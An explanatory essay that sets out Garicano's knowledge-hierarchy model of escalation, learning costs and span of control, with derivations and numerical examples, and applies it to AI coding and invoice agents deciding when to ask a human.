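# Knowledge hierarchies and escalation when communication becomes cheap

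## Routine problems, exceptions and the choice between knowing and asking

A knowledge hierarchy is an organization in which each level solves the problems it knows how to solve and passes the rest to a level that knows more. The economist Luis Garicano gave the idea its standard form in "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production" (2000), which explains why firms have layers and how much each layer should handle alone. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) surveys later work on the idea, including its use in studying wage inequality, firm growth, international trade and offshoring. The theory is about people, but AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, now face what looks like much the same choice when they must either settle a question alone or interrupt a human who knows the answer.

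### A coding agent with a question

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a piece of software, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs it. Suppose the user wants a new application for taking bookings. The agent can solve most problems without help by looking up how a library works, running the tests, reading the error message and fixing the line. Then it has to pick a database. Several would work, and the user's company may already pay for one of them, but the agent can't tell that from the files.

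Anthropic's developer documentation gives examples of what an agent may need to ask a user, such as which database to use or whether it may delete files. The agent writes the question with two to four possible answers, and the application shows them to the user. Work then stops until the user answers, with no time limit.

The agent could also guess. A correct guess avoids the need to ask, but a wrong one may be discovered only after the agent has built a lot of code on it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built test tasks around such gaps. Their annotators took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop has to be to count as quick. It can't find the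 threshold by searching, so it has to ask a language model standing in for the human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when every gap was filled in beforehand, but 39.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask about them.

More recent models still depend heavily on answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave coding agents only an incomplete request from the client. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, delivered working software on 6% of the jobs when it could not ask questions and on 49% when it could question a simulated client before starting. Given the full requirements from the outset, it delivered on 75%, so missing information does not account for all the failures in the other two conditions.

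An agent can still ask too many questions. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks its user fifty questions in one task is slower than a person doing the work by hand.

### Management by exception

Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never got up to him and that he worked on exceptions. Garicano quotes him in the 2000 paper. This practice is called management by exception. People lower down deal with common problems, and people higher up see only what those below them could not handle.

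Workers need to ask fewer questions when they learn the common problems and managers learn the rare ones. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) explain why in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. If the shop floor had learned the rare problems and managers the common ones, workers would have to refer nearly every problem to a manager. If the two groups then exchanged what they know, the number of questions would fall although nobody had learned anything extra. For the same reason, junior lawyers in a law firm prepare the documents and partners add the expert knowledge.

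A hierarchy is useful when it is hard to match a problem to the right person, so someone has to try the problem first and find out that it is beyond them. Not all specialized knowledge needs one. Someone with an electrical fault can call an electrician directly, because it is clear from the kind of problem whom to call.

The idea is older than Sloan's remark. Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, described the manager of a large business swamped by letters and reports, each of which he believes he should initial. His remedy, the "exception principle", was to give this manager short comparative summaries in which an assistant had marked the departures from past averages, the especially good ones as well as the bad. Taylor's exceptions are items in a report on work already under way, and someone other than the worker picks them out. In a knowledge hierarchy, an exception is a request for help,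 and it reaches the manager only if the worker recognizes that help is needed. A coding agent is in the worker's position, so if it does not notice that "quick" has no definition, it will not ask its user for one.

### What it costs to know and what it costs to ask

A worker who lacks an answer can learn it or take up the time of someone who knows it. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a plant manager and a decision on new equipment. The firm can teach the manager enough about cash flow, risk and financial decisions to decide well. If headquarters decides instead, the firm avoids the training but has to communicate every time such a decision comes up. Because the firm trains each person once but every question takes up time, it makes sense to learn the common problems and ask about the rare ones.

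A few terms will recur from here on, always in the same sense:

- worker: whoever meets a problem first, a person or an AI agent;
- solver: whoever the worker asks when the worker does not know the answer;
- exception: a problem outside what the worker has learned to handle;
- escalation: passing a problem or decision to a solver instead of settling it oneself;
- autonomy: the fraction of problems that workers settle without asking;
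- helping cost: the solver's time taken by one question;
- learning cost: the cost of giving a worker or solver one more unit of knowledge;
- span of control: the number of workers one solver can serve.

Whether a problem is an exception depends on the worker as much as on the problem. A noise in a gearbox is routine for an experienced mechanic but an exception for an apprentice, until the apprentice has worked on enough gearboxes to recognize it.

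Autonomy in this sense is the share of problems a worker settles alone, regardless of their importance. A worker who settles nine out of ten has an autonomy of 90%. People who study AI agents often use the word more loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for instance, uses it for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and measures it partly by how long the agent works before it stops. An agent can work for an hour without stopping because it met no difficult questions or because it guessed at the answers instead of asking.

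The helping cost covers only the time of the solver, who is the scarce party and produces nothing else while answering. The cost of asking, as used here, also includes the work of writing the question, the interruption to the solver's other work, and any time the worker sits idle waiting for the reply. The two can vary separately. If a user needs only ten seconds to choose a database but does so three hours after the agent asked, the helping cost is tiny but the cost of asking is still high.

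Span of control depends on how often workers ask for help and how long each answer takes. A solver whose workers seldom need help, or need it only briefly, can support many more of them than one whose workers ask constantly.

### The ambassador and the nurse

Cheaper technology can increase or reduce workers' autonomy, and Bloom and colleagues open their paper with an example of each. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide even matters of war and peace. Getting instructions from home took too long, so the government had to send someone with good judgment. Once messages became cheap, the ministry could make the large decisions, and the ambassador was left to attend events and explain positions. Nurses, however, have gained autonomy. They now diagnose and treat many complaints that used to require a physician, often without the patient seeing a doctor.

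Asking became easier for the ambassador, so it was less worthwhile to station knowledge abroad. More decisions went home, and the ambassador's autonomy shrank. For the nurse, learning became easier. Information that a doctor once had to remember became easy to look up, so fewer cases counted as exceptions and the nurse's autonomy grew. Computers and networks made both asking and learning easier, which is why Bloom and colleagues object to treating "information and communication technology" as a single quantity. They expect easier access to information to move decisions down the hierarchy and easier communication to move them up, and they test this prediction on American and European manufacturers.

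The two stories illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence for it. The source for the ambassador's decline is a sentence in Wikipedia, and much else has changed for nurses, including their training and what the law lets them do.

The same two forces also affect a single coding agent. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team built its question menu. The agent could already ask questions in plain text, but users took longer than necessary to answer. The team first tried attaching questions to the agent's plan, but this confused the model because the answers might contradict the plan. The team then asked for questions in a fixed text format, but the model would add sentences or drop options. The third attempt was a dedicated tool that displays the choices and pauses the agent until the user picks one. The tool deliberately made asking easier, the same kind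 of change that reduced the ambassador's role.

The article also describes a change like the nurse's. In early versions, software indexed the user's code in advance and gave the agent the passages that seemed relevant. Later the team gave the agent a search tool so that it could find what it needed by itself. Easier access to knowledge should lead the agent to ask less, while a quicker way of answering its questions should lead it to ask more. It is therefore hard to tell which of the two was at work just by counting the agent's questions before and after a year of such improvements.

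### The agent as worker, the human as solver

The vocabulary carries over to AI agents easily enough:

| Term | In a firm | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Production worker, junior lawyer, plant manager | The agent |
| Solver | Manager, partner, headquarters | The user or another human in charge |
| Exception | A fault or case beyond the worker's training | A question the agent cannot settle from its training, its files or its tools |
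| Helping cost | The manager's time per question | The human's time to read, think and reply |
| Learning cost | Training and experience | Further training of the model, written instructions, access to documents |
| Span of control | Workers per manager | Agents per human |

The mapping is a hypothesis, even though the theory's vocabulary fits, and there are reasons to doubt it from the start.

In a firm of the kind Garicano describes, the solver knows more than the worker. A coding agent, however, may know far more about databases than the user it asks. The user knows other things, such as which supplier the company already pays or what a "quick" stop means to the people who will read the report. An agent may also ask for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. For example, it may ask before deleting files even when it knows how to delete them and which ones to delete. Anthropic used Claude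 to classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing passwords or access for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%.

In the theory, workers ask whenever they meet something they have not learned, and the firm decides how much they should learn by weighing the cost of learning against the cost of asking. Asking was easy in the test by Li and colleagues, because the simulated client was always available and the agents could ask any number of questions. Yet when the agents chose to stop, they had on average obtained full answers on only about a third to a half of the requirements missing from the original request. Their instructions discouraged long generic questionnaires, which may partly explain this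 result. But an agent will not ask about a gap it has not noticed, however easy asking becomes.

Finally, the theory treats a hierarchy as a way to economize on knowledge. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a rival view, in which hierarchies exist because the people in them want different things and someone has to control their behavior. Much of the concern about AI agents is also about conflicting goals and control, and a theory of who knows what does little to address it.

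Where the mapping does hold, it bears on the practical question of how much of people's time their agents will take. When questions become quicker to answer, an agent may ask more of them, so the total time the user spends answering could rise or fall. Suppose an agent asks ten questions a day, and a better menu cuts the time the user needs for each from two minutes to one. If the agent now asks fifteen questions, the user's daily total drops from twenty minutes to fifteen. If it asks thirty, the total rises to thirty minutes.

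## Garicano's model: who learns what and who asks whom

How many questions workers ask depends on how much they have learned, and how much is worth learning depends on how easily they can get help. Garicano's model determines learning and asking together, starting with a worker who has nobody to ask.

### A worker alone

Garicano assumes that production takes both time and knowledge. A worker spends one unit of time on each task, and each task poses a problem. The task yields one unit of output if the worker knows the answer and nothing otherwise. Adding workers who also lack the knowledge does not help, because, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out, ten people who can't program a robot will get no further than one.

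Suppose a mechanic works on one machine a day. Spread over the mechanic's working days, training to fix one more kind of fault costs the equivalent of 0.05 repaired machines a day. The most common fault occurs in 30% of machines, the next in 20%, then 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, followed by many rarer ones. The mechanic should learn to fix the first four, because the fourth adds 0.07 repairs a day, which exceeds its cost of 0.05, while the fifth would add only 0.04. The mechanic then repairs 69% of the machines, which leaves 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 machines a day after the cost of training.

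Garicano replaces the list of faults with a continuous line. Each point z on the line is a problem, with the commonest problems first, and f(z) measures how common the problems at z are. F(z) is the share of all problems that lie between 0 and z. Learning a stretch of length one costs c, the learning cost. A worker who learns everything from 0 to Z therefore has a net output of

F(Z) − cZ

and does best to stop where f(Z) = c. At that point the next problem is only just common enough to be worth learning.

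The mechanic was right to skip the fifth fault, but ten mechanics between them would meet it 0.4 times a day, so it would be worthwhile for one person to learn it if the others could ask. Knowledge does not wear out with use, so only the time of the person who has it limits how often others can draw on it.

### The price of a question

Garicano makes three assumptions about the helping cost, h. First, only the solver bears it, so the model leaves out any time workers lose writing a question or waiting for the reply. Second, a solver who doesn't know the answer still spends h, because it takes time to understand a question well enough to see that it is too hard. Third, h is less than 1, meaning that a question takes less time than a task, because the solver only explains what to do and the worker then does it.

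Workers who know the problems up to z pass up a fraction 1 − F(z) of what they meet. This fraction is the escalation share. Multiplied by h, it gives the solver load, which is the solver time that an average task uses. A solver with one unit of time can then serve

1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

workers. If a question takes half as long as a task and workers escalate 20% of their problems, the solver load is 0.1 and one solver can serve ten workers. If the workers learn enough to escalate only 10%, one solver can serve twenty. So a firm that trains its workers also gets more out of its solvers.

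Solvers should learn far more than a lone worker would. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, study a team of n workers with one solver and find that the solver should keep learning until n·f(Z) = c. The lone worker's rule was f(Z) = c, and the factor n appears because the solver can use each piece of knowledge for the whole team. With ten workers and the mechanic's numbers, the solver should learn any fault that occurs in more than 0.5% of machines, whereas the lone mechanic stops at 5%. Garicano and Prat add that spreading an expert's knowledge across a team is worthwhile only if the workers are good enough to handle the easy questions themselves.

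A worker who is stuck can't tell who has the answer, so it is best to ask someone who knows a little more, then someone who knows more than that, until a solver recognizes the problem or it becomes too unlikely that anyone will. Each attempt takes another h of a solver's time. If h is 0.5, a problem that only the third solver in line can handle takes 1.5 units of solver time, which is more than the task itself takes.

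### Four properties of the best organization

The firm in the model chooses how many groups to have, how large to make them, what each group learns, how members divide their time between producing and helping, and whom they ask in what order. It makes these choices to maximize output per person, net of learning costs. Garicano proves that the best arrangement must have four properties.

The first property is that everyone either produces or solves problems, and nobody does both. Suppose ten people each spend half the day producing and half answering questions. The firm could instead have five of them produce all day and the other five answer questions all day. The total hours spent on each activity would stay the same, and if everyone kept the same knowledge, so would output and learning costs. But the firm could then match what people learn to what they do. Those who only answer questions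 could drop the common problems that nobody asks about, and those who only produce could drop the rare ones they had learned mainly to help others. Since the firm could also leave everyone's knowledge unchanged, it cannot lose by specializing and will usually gain.

Garicano and Prat give a shorter argument for their team with one solver. Every hour the solver spends helping is worth the same, so if the solver gains by helping for one hour, the solver gains most by helping all day.

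Only one group should produce. If two groups of producers had different knowledge, one would normally yield more per person after the firm had paid for its learning and the solver time it used, so the firm would do better to train all its producers like that group.

The second property is that knowledge does not overlap between levels. A question reaches a solver only after a worker has tried the problem and failed, so a solver would never use knowledge that the workers already have. The firm can therefore save the cost of teaching it to solvers without losing any output. The same holds between one level of solvers and the next. In a workshop organized this way, the most senior mechanic would know how to repair a fault that occurs once in five years but not how to change a worn belt.

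The third property is management by exception, in which workers learn the most common problems and solvers learn the rarer ones. The proof works by swapping what the two groups know. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each do one task a day, and a question takes half a day to answer. The solvers know how to clear a jammed feeder, which is needed in 10% of tasks, while the workers know how to mend a cracked housing, which is needed in 2%. The two repairs are equally hard to learn. Every day, ten workers have to ask about a jammed feeder, which takes five days of solver time.

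Now let the two groups trade what they know. Three things could change, and the proof checks each of them:

- Learning costs stay the same, because every worker and every solver gives up one piece of knowledge and takes on another that costs just as much.
- Someone in the firm still knows how to make each repair, so the same share of tasks succeeds.
- Workers now clear the feeders themselves and ask only about cracked housings. They ask two questions a day instead of ten, and the solver time this takes drops from five days to one.

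The swap frees four solvers to move into production. Their work there adds output, though the help they will need themselves offsets part of the gain.

Nothing in this depends on the particular numbers. For any two stretches of the line that have the same length, A known to the solvers and B known to the n workers, the swap saves

n·h·(F(A) − F(B))

of solver time, where F(A) and F(B) are the shares of problems in each stretch. The saving is positive whenever A is more common than B. A firm can go on making such swaps until no solver knows a problem that is commoner than one the workers know. It can do the same between two levels of solvers, because moving the commoner problems to the lower level means that fewer questions have to travel further up. When no useful swap is left, the knowledge of the firm runs in order of frequency from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top.

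The fourth property is that each layer is smaller than the one below it. The number of solvers a layer needs is the number of workers, times the share of problems that nobody lower down has solved, times h. If 100 workers solve 80% of their problems and h = 0.5, the first layer needs 10 solvers. If these solve three quarters of the problems they receive, 5% of all problems reach the next layer, which needs 2.5 solvers. Each later layer is smaller because fewer problems reach it. The first layer is smaller than the group of workers because workers escalate only some of their problems and a question takes less time than a task.

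### Rare problems and difficult ones

In everyday speech, an expert is someone who can solve hard problems, which are not necessarily rare. Garicano's result also covers experts in this sense.

Suppose two faults each occur in 5% of machines, but the easy repair costs 0.02 per person to learn and the hard one 0.10. The firm has 100 workers and 10 solvers. If the workers learn the hard repair and the solvers the easy one, the firm pays 100 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 10.2. If they swap repairs, it pays 100 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 3. The workers ask five questions a day in both cases, so the solvers are equally busy and the firm repairs as many machines. When problems differed in frequency, the swap saved solver time, but here it saves 7.2 in training because there are fewer solvers than workers to teach the hard repair.

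The same theorem covers both cases if the problems are laid out so that equal lengths on the line cost equal amounts to learn. A repair that costs five times as much to learn then takes up five times the length. Its frequency is spread more thinly, so f is lower there and the repair moves back in the order. A problem's place therefore depends on its frequency per unit of learning cost. A fault that occurs in 10% of machines and costs 0.10 to learn belongs higher up the hierarchy than one that occurs in 4% and costs 0.02, even though the first is more than twice as common.

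### An exact solution

To find out how much each level should learn, the model needs a particular shape for f. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, for which

F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz).

The parameter λ is the predictability of the work. When λ is large, problems crowd together among the common ones, and a little knowledge deals with most of them. When it is small, they are spread over a long tail. For this case the best organization has a simple description:

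- span of control: s = λ/c − ln h
- knowledge of each solver: (1/λ) ln s
- knowledge of each worker: (1/λ) ln(hs)
- net output per person: 1 − (c/λ)(1 + ln(hs))

Here s is the number of people in a layer for each person in the layer above, and "knowledge" is the length of the stretch someone learns. The formulas hold when hs is at least 1. If it is lower, help takes so little time that the workers should learn nothing.

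The solution is simple because an exponential distribution is memoryless. Once people lower down have dealt with the first stretch of problems, the remaining ones thin out at the same rate as the full set did. Each layer of solvers is therefore in the same position as the layer below, but with fewer questions to answer. As a result, all solvers learn stretches of equal length, and the layers shrink by a constant factor. The hierarchy has no natural top, because if one layer of solvers is worth adding, so is another above it.

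The length of those stretches follows from counting questions. Solvers who learn a stretch of length k can't answer a fraction e^(−λk) of the questions that reach them, so the layer above needs e^(−λk) times as many solvers. Each layer of solvers is therefore s = e^(λk) times as large as the one above it, which gives k = (1/λ) ln s. A worker who learns a stretch of length z passes up e^(−λz) questions per unit of time, which take h·e^(−λz) of solver time. One solver can therefore serve s = e^(λz)/h workers, which gives z = (1/λ) ln(hs).

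Since h is less than 1, workers learn less than solvers do. With h = 0.5, a solver handles two questions in the time a worker takes for one task, so the solver has twice as many chances to use what they know.

It remains to find s. When every layer is smaller than the last by the factor s, workers make up 1 − 1/s of the staff. Somebody eventually solves every problem, so 1 − 1/s is also the output per person before learning costs. Subtracting the learning costs of workers and solvers leaves

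1 − 1/s − (c/λ)(ln s + (1 − 1/s) ln h).

A larger span puts more of the staff into production, but solvers can serve more people only if those people send up fewer questions, which requires everyone to learn more. Net output is highest at s = λ/c − ln h, and substituting this value into the expression gives the last formula in the list. The learning cost and predictability affect the span and net output only through their ratio, so halving the learning cost has the same effect on both as doubling predictability.

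Take λ/c = 5 and h = 0.5. The first number means that the very commonest problems are five times as common as they need to be for a lone worker to learn them. The second means that a question takes half as long as a task. The span is then 5 − ln 0.5, or about 5.7. A firm of 1,000 people would look like this:

| Layer | People | Share of all problems settled there |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 824 | 64.9% |
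| First solvers | 145 | 29.0% |
| Second solvers | 25 | 5.1% |
| Third solvers | 4 to 5 | 0.9% |
| All higher layers | 1 | 0.2% |

Net output per person in the hierarchy is about 0.59. A worker alone would learn until λe^(−λZ) = c, solve 80% of problems and have a net output of about 0.48, so the hierarchy produces nearly a quarter more per person.

Most of that gain comes from lower learning costs, which are 0.23 per person in the hierarchy and 0.32 for people working alone. Very little comes from solving more problems. Before learning costs, output per person is only 0.82 in the hierarchy, compared with 0.80 for people working alone, because almost a fifth of the hierarchy's staff answer questions instead of producing. Together, the firm's members can solve practically any problem, yet the average member has learned less than someone who works alone. Workers are also less autonomous, solving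 65% of their problems themselves, compared with 80% for someone who works alone.

The general formula for a lone worker's net output is 1 − (c/λ)(1 + ln(λ/c)). The formula for the hierarchy is the same, except that it has hs in place of λ/c. If h were 1, the span would be λ/c and the two outputs would be equal, so a firm would have no reason to set up a hierarchy. For any h below 1, the hierarchy has the higher net output, provided that the most common problems are worth learning.

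### When solvers have to know everything below them

Senior mechanics presumably know how to change a belt, and one who had never learned the ordinary repairs might not understand a worker's question about a difficult one. Garicano and Prat therefore use a version of the model in which solvers must know everything the workers know, as well as the exceptions. A second layer of solvers would likewise have to know what the workers and the first layer know.

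This version has far fewer layers. The table below gives the net output per person in both versions, with λ/c = 5 and h = 0.5 as before:

| Layers of solvers | Solvers learn only exceptions | Solvers also know everything below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| One | 0.575 | 0.543 |
| Two | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Best possible | 0.591 (no limit on layers) | 0.545 (two layers) |

When solvers learn only exceptions, the third layer costs no more per person than the first, but when they must also know everything the layers below them know, each new layer has more to learn than the last. In the example, a worker's knowledge costs about 0.22 units of output, a first solver's about 0.64 and a second solver's about 1.1. A third solver's would cost about 1.6. Each question takes half a unit of the third solver's time, so an answer costs slightly more than one unit of output, including what the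 solver could have produced in another job. A solved problem is worth only one unit, and the third solver can't solve every problem that arrives.

Even when solvers learn only exceptions, a single layer of them provides about 86% of the gain over working alone that an unlimited hierarchy would provide. The easiest arrangement to picture, one solver helping several workers, therefore captures most of the value of asking in the theory.

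### What the model takes for granted

The results depend on six assumptions, some of which are easy to miss because they appear in the set-up and not in the equations.

Garicano's model requires knowledge to be tacit, meaning that people can't easily write it down or codify it. Garicano and Prat explain that a worker and a solver then have to talk a problem through before they can tell whether the solver knows the answer, which makes it costly to match problems with the people who can solve them. Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2024), in *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems*, let workers identify a problem before anyone tries to solve it. Garicano's hierarchy remains the best organization if identifying problems costs as much as solving them, but if identifying them is cheap, workers send the problems they can identify straight to the right solver.

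The model also assumes that workers refer problems honestly. They try every problem they know how to solve and pass only the rest to solvers, who answer as well as they can. Everyone in the model wants the firm to produce as much as possible, so no worker pretends not to understand a dull task to get rid of it, or hides a failure to avoid looking incompetent.

In the model, workers always recognize when they cannot solve a problem. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe workers who "don't know what they don't know", but they mean only that these workers can't tell what kind of problem they have or who could solve it. Nobody finishes a task wrongly while believing it is right, so the only consequence of a failed attempt is the question that follows.

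In the model, problems lie on a continuous line, so the chance of meeting exactly the same one twice is zero. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that workers therefore learn nothing from the answers they receive. Apprentices in a real workshop plainly do learn from answers. If answers teach, a question is partly a form of training, and a firm that considered only the time questions take would encourage too few of them.

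Everyone starts out identical and faces the same learning cost, so solvers differ from workers only in what they have studied. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's version, a solver's higher wage only repays the extra learning, so everyone is equally well off. Their later models let people differ in skill. The most skilled people then become solvers, and the best workers are matched with the best solvers. This is because a very good solver is wasted on a small team, and a solver has time for a large team only if its workers seldom need help.

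Finally, the firm can have any number of solvers, including fractions of a person, like the four and a half people in the third layer of solvers in the example above. A firm can therefore double its output by doubling every layer, and the best organization is the same at any size. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg remark that a corner shop would then use a few minutes of the organization that runs Walmart. They prefer a version, by Lorenzo Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg, in which every firm has exactly one person at the top. That person's time can't be doubled, so the best organization depends on the firm's size. A firm that grows without adding a layer has to train its people to ask less, but if it adds one, those in the existing layers can know less than before.

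In *Division of labor and the organization of knowledge in production*, Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) gave Garicano's problem to groups of people in a laboratory. The members decided what to learn and how to use it. In some conditions, it was best for everyone to learn the common problems and produce. In others, it was best for one member to give up production, learn the rare problems and be available to help the rest. Klockmann and colleagues report that most groups eventually found the best arrangement, but that it took them time and some settled on an inefficient division of labor.

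## What happens to escalation when asking becomes cheaper or dearer

When solvers can answer faster, workers have less reason to learn, so they ask more. In Garicano's model, the extra questions use up most of the time that faster answers would otherwise save.

### Three changes to the best organization

Garicano's propositions 5 to 7 concern how the best organization changes with the helping cost, the learning cost and the predictability of the work. For the exponential case, the directions of change follow from the formulas for the span and for workers' knowledge:

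| Change | Share of problems workers settle alone | Share of incoming questions each layer of solvers settles | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping cost falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Learning cost falls | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Predictability rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

When each question takes less of a solver's time, knowledge moves up the hierarchy. Solvers can handle more questions in a day, so it is worth learning more, and workers can learn less.

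More predictable work has the same effects as easier learning. If a garage starts to service only one make of car, its mechanics will need help less often, even if their training hasn't improved, whereas accepting any vehicle will make them need help more often.

All three changes widen the span of control, so you can't tell from a wider span which one has happened. Workers' autonomy is a better guide, since it falls when asking becomes cheaper and rises in the other two cases. The number of layers can also help. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg find that a firm with one person at the top needs fewer layers of managers when learning becomes cheaper, and more when communication does. A hierarchy saves on learning by letting workers ask managers, so it saves less when learning is cheap and more when asking is.

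In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's models with people of different skill, cheaper communication lets the best solvers lead larger teams and earn more. It also makes pay among workers more equal, because a good worker's main advantage is needing less of a solver's time, and cheaper communication shrinks that advantage. They offer this as an explanation for why, from the late 1980s, the American wage gap between high and middle earners widened while the gap between middle and low earners shrank slightly.

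### How fast the questions multiply

The size of the response is a short derivation from Garicano's published solution. Workers learn a stretch of length z = (1/λ) ln(hs), where λ is predictability, h the helping cost and s the span. The escalation share is therefore

1 − F(z) = e^(−λz) = 1/(hs)

Each question takes h of a solver's time, so the first layer of solvers spends h × 1/(hs) = 1/s on each worker.

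The span is s = λ/c − ln h, where c is the learning cost. If h falls by 1%, s rises by about 0.01, which is 1/s percent of its value. The product hs therefore falls by only 1 − 1/s percent, and the escalation share rises by the same percentage. In economists' terms, the elasticity of the escalation share with respect to the helping cost is

−(1 − 1/s).

With a span of 5.7, this is −0.82, so when questions become 1% quicker to answer, workers ask about 0.82% more of them. Answering the extra questions takes up more than four-fifths of the time the first solvers would otherwise have saved.

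With λ/c = 5, as in the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 people, larger cuts in the helping cost have these effects:

| Helping cost h | Escalation share | Span of control | First-layer solver time per 100 tasks | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 5.7 | 17.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 54% | 6.2 | 16.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 6.6 | 15.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.144 | 100% | 6.9 | 14.4 | 0.80 |

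From the first row to the third, the time per question falls by 60%, but the solvers' time per task falls by only 14% because workers ask more than twice as many questions. The firm still gains a good deal because it spends much less on training workers.

When h falls to about 0.144, hs reaches 1 and workers learn nothing. They ask about every problem and carry out the answer, much as the ambassador did once the ministry could send instructions. Since they can't ask more often than that, no extra questions offset the solver time saved by further cuts in h. One solver can then serve 1/h workers, which grows without limit as h approaches zero.

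In the model in Farach's *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, but only to a minimum above zero. The remaining time goes to consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. Suppose a manager with a 40-hour week spends two hours on each worker, including half an hour on such decisions. The manager can look after 20 people now and at most 80, however good the AI becomes. Farach assumes this minimum rather than measuring it, and leaves out any change in what the workers know.

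### When every problem must be solved

In Garicano's model, the firm can leave a problem unsolved if it's too rare to be worth anyone's attention. Bloom and colleagues use a simpler version with two layers, in which the firm must solve every problem. Managers know all the answers, and the firm decides only how much the workers should learn.

Let W be the price of a unit of solver time, including what the solver earns for knowing more than the workers. For each task the firm then pays

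cz + hW(1 − F(z))

on top of the worker's basic wage. The first term is the cost of the worker's knowledge and the second is the cost of the questions. Output is the same whatever the worker learns, so the firm minimizes this sum. It should stop teaching at the point where

c = hW·f(z).

The left side is the cost, per unit of length, of teaching one more small stretch of problems, and the right side is the solver time that this would save. If h falls, the two sides balance only at a larger f, that is, at a more common problem, so the worker should learn less. This is the first half of Bloom and colleagues' Proposition 1. They leave the effect on the span open, because workers ask more questions but each takes less time. They also show that the result applies one level up, where a plant manager asks headquarters.

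With exponential problems, f(z) = λ(1 − F(z)). Putting this into the condition gives a further derivation from their published equations:

- escalation share: c/(hλW)
- solver load: c/(λW)

These hold as long as the escalation share is below 100%. The solver load doesn't depend on the helping cost. When questions take half as long, workers ask exactly twice as many, so the solver is as busy as before.

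Garicano's solution has the same structure, but W changes with h. Employing a first-layer solver for a unit of time costs the firm what that person could have produced elsewhere, plus the cost of the solver's learning and of any help the solver needs from above. In the exponential solution these costs add up to W = cs/λ, so the solver load c/(λW) equals 1/s. As answering gets faster, everybody in the firm becomes more productive and a solver's time becomes more valuable. With λ/c = 5, W rises from 1.14 units of output at h = 0.5 to 1.32 at h = 0.2. Because W rises, solver time per worker declines slightly in Garicano's version, although it stays constant when W is fixed.

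### An agent that asks an accountant

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process 1,000 supplier invoices a week. When the agent is stuck, it asks an accountant whose time costs $100 an hour. Let λ = 4 and c = $4 per task. One unit of knowledge then covers 98% of the problems that invoices raise, and it costs $4 per invoice once the company has spread the expense of instructions, documents and further training over the agent's work. (A company that gives many copies of the agent the same knowledge may be able to spread the expense much more thinly.)

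The formula for the escalation share gives 4/(h × 4 × 100), with h in hours. For a question of 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, this is 5%. The whole range looks like this:

| Time per question | Escalation share | Accountant's time per invoice | Cost of that time | Cost of teaching the agent | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5% | 36 seconds | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 6 minutes | 10% | 36 seconds | $1.00 | $2.30 | $3.30 |
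| 3 minutes | 20% | 36 seconds | $1.00 | $1.61 | $2.61 |
| 1.2 minutes | 50% | 36 seconds | $1.00 | $0.69 | $1.69 |

The accountant spends ten hours a week on the agent's questions in every row. That time covers 50 questions of 12 minutes each in the first row and 500 questions of just over a minute each in the last. The company's costs fall by more than half, but all the savings come from teaching the agent less. The accountant also has ten times as many interruptions, which the model doesn't include.

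These figures compare companies that have each chosen the best amount of teaching given the time it takes to answer a question. They don't describe what happens right after a company installs a better menu for answering questions. At that point, the agent knows as much about handling invoices as it did before. If it keeps escalating 5% of them and each question takes 1.2 minutes, the accountant's ten hours fall to one.

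The other nine hours return only if someone changes what the agent knows or has to do. The company might stop updating the instructions, switch to a cheaper and less capable model, or send the agent invoices from a country whose tax rules nobody has explained to it. These changes may be sensible when help is easy to get, and all of them lead the agent to ask more questions.

### Whether people spend more time answering

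The accountant's hours stay constant because the problems follow an exponential distribution. For other distributions, cheaper questions can take up more of people's time or less. The general rule is again a derivation from Bloom and colleagues' model. Their condition for the best amount of learning can be written as h = c/(W·f(z)), and multiplying both sides by the escalation share gives

solver load = h(1 − F(z)) = (c/W) × (1 − F(z))/f(z).

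The ratio f/(1 − F) is the hazard rate, the share of the remaining questions that the next lesson would remove. When asking becomes cheaper, workers learn less and z falls. If the hazard rate rises with z, it is lower at the new point and solvers become busier. If it falls with z, solvers become less busy. The span is one divided by the solver load, so, at least for a given price of solver time, this also settles the effect on the span that Bloom and colleagues left open.

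Suppose a question takes a quarter of the time it used to. Teaching someone to solve a problem is then worthwhile only if the problem is at least four times as common as the rarest one taught before. With less teaching, solvers get more questions, and they become busier if the number more than quadruples.

An agent that checks expense claims against a rulebook may have a rising hazard rate, because the book is finite and each of the last few rules removes a large share of the remaining questions. But if the rules also become rarer at an even pace through the book, the company has to give up most of the book before it reaches rules that are four times as common.

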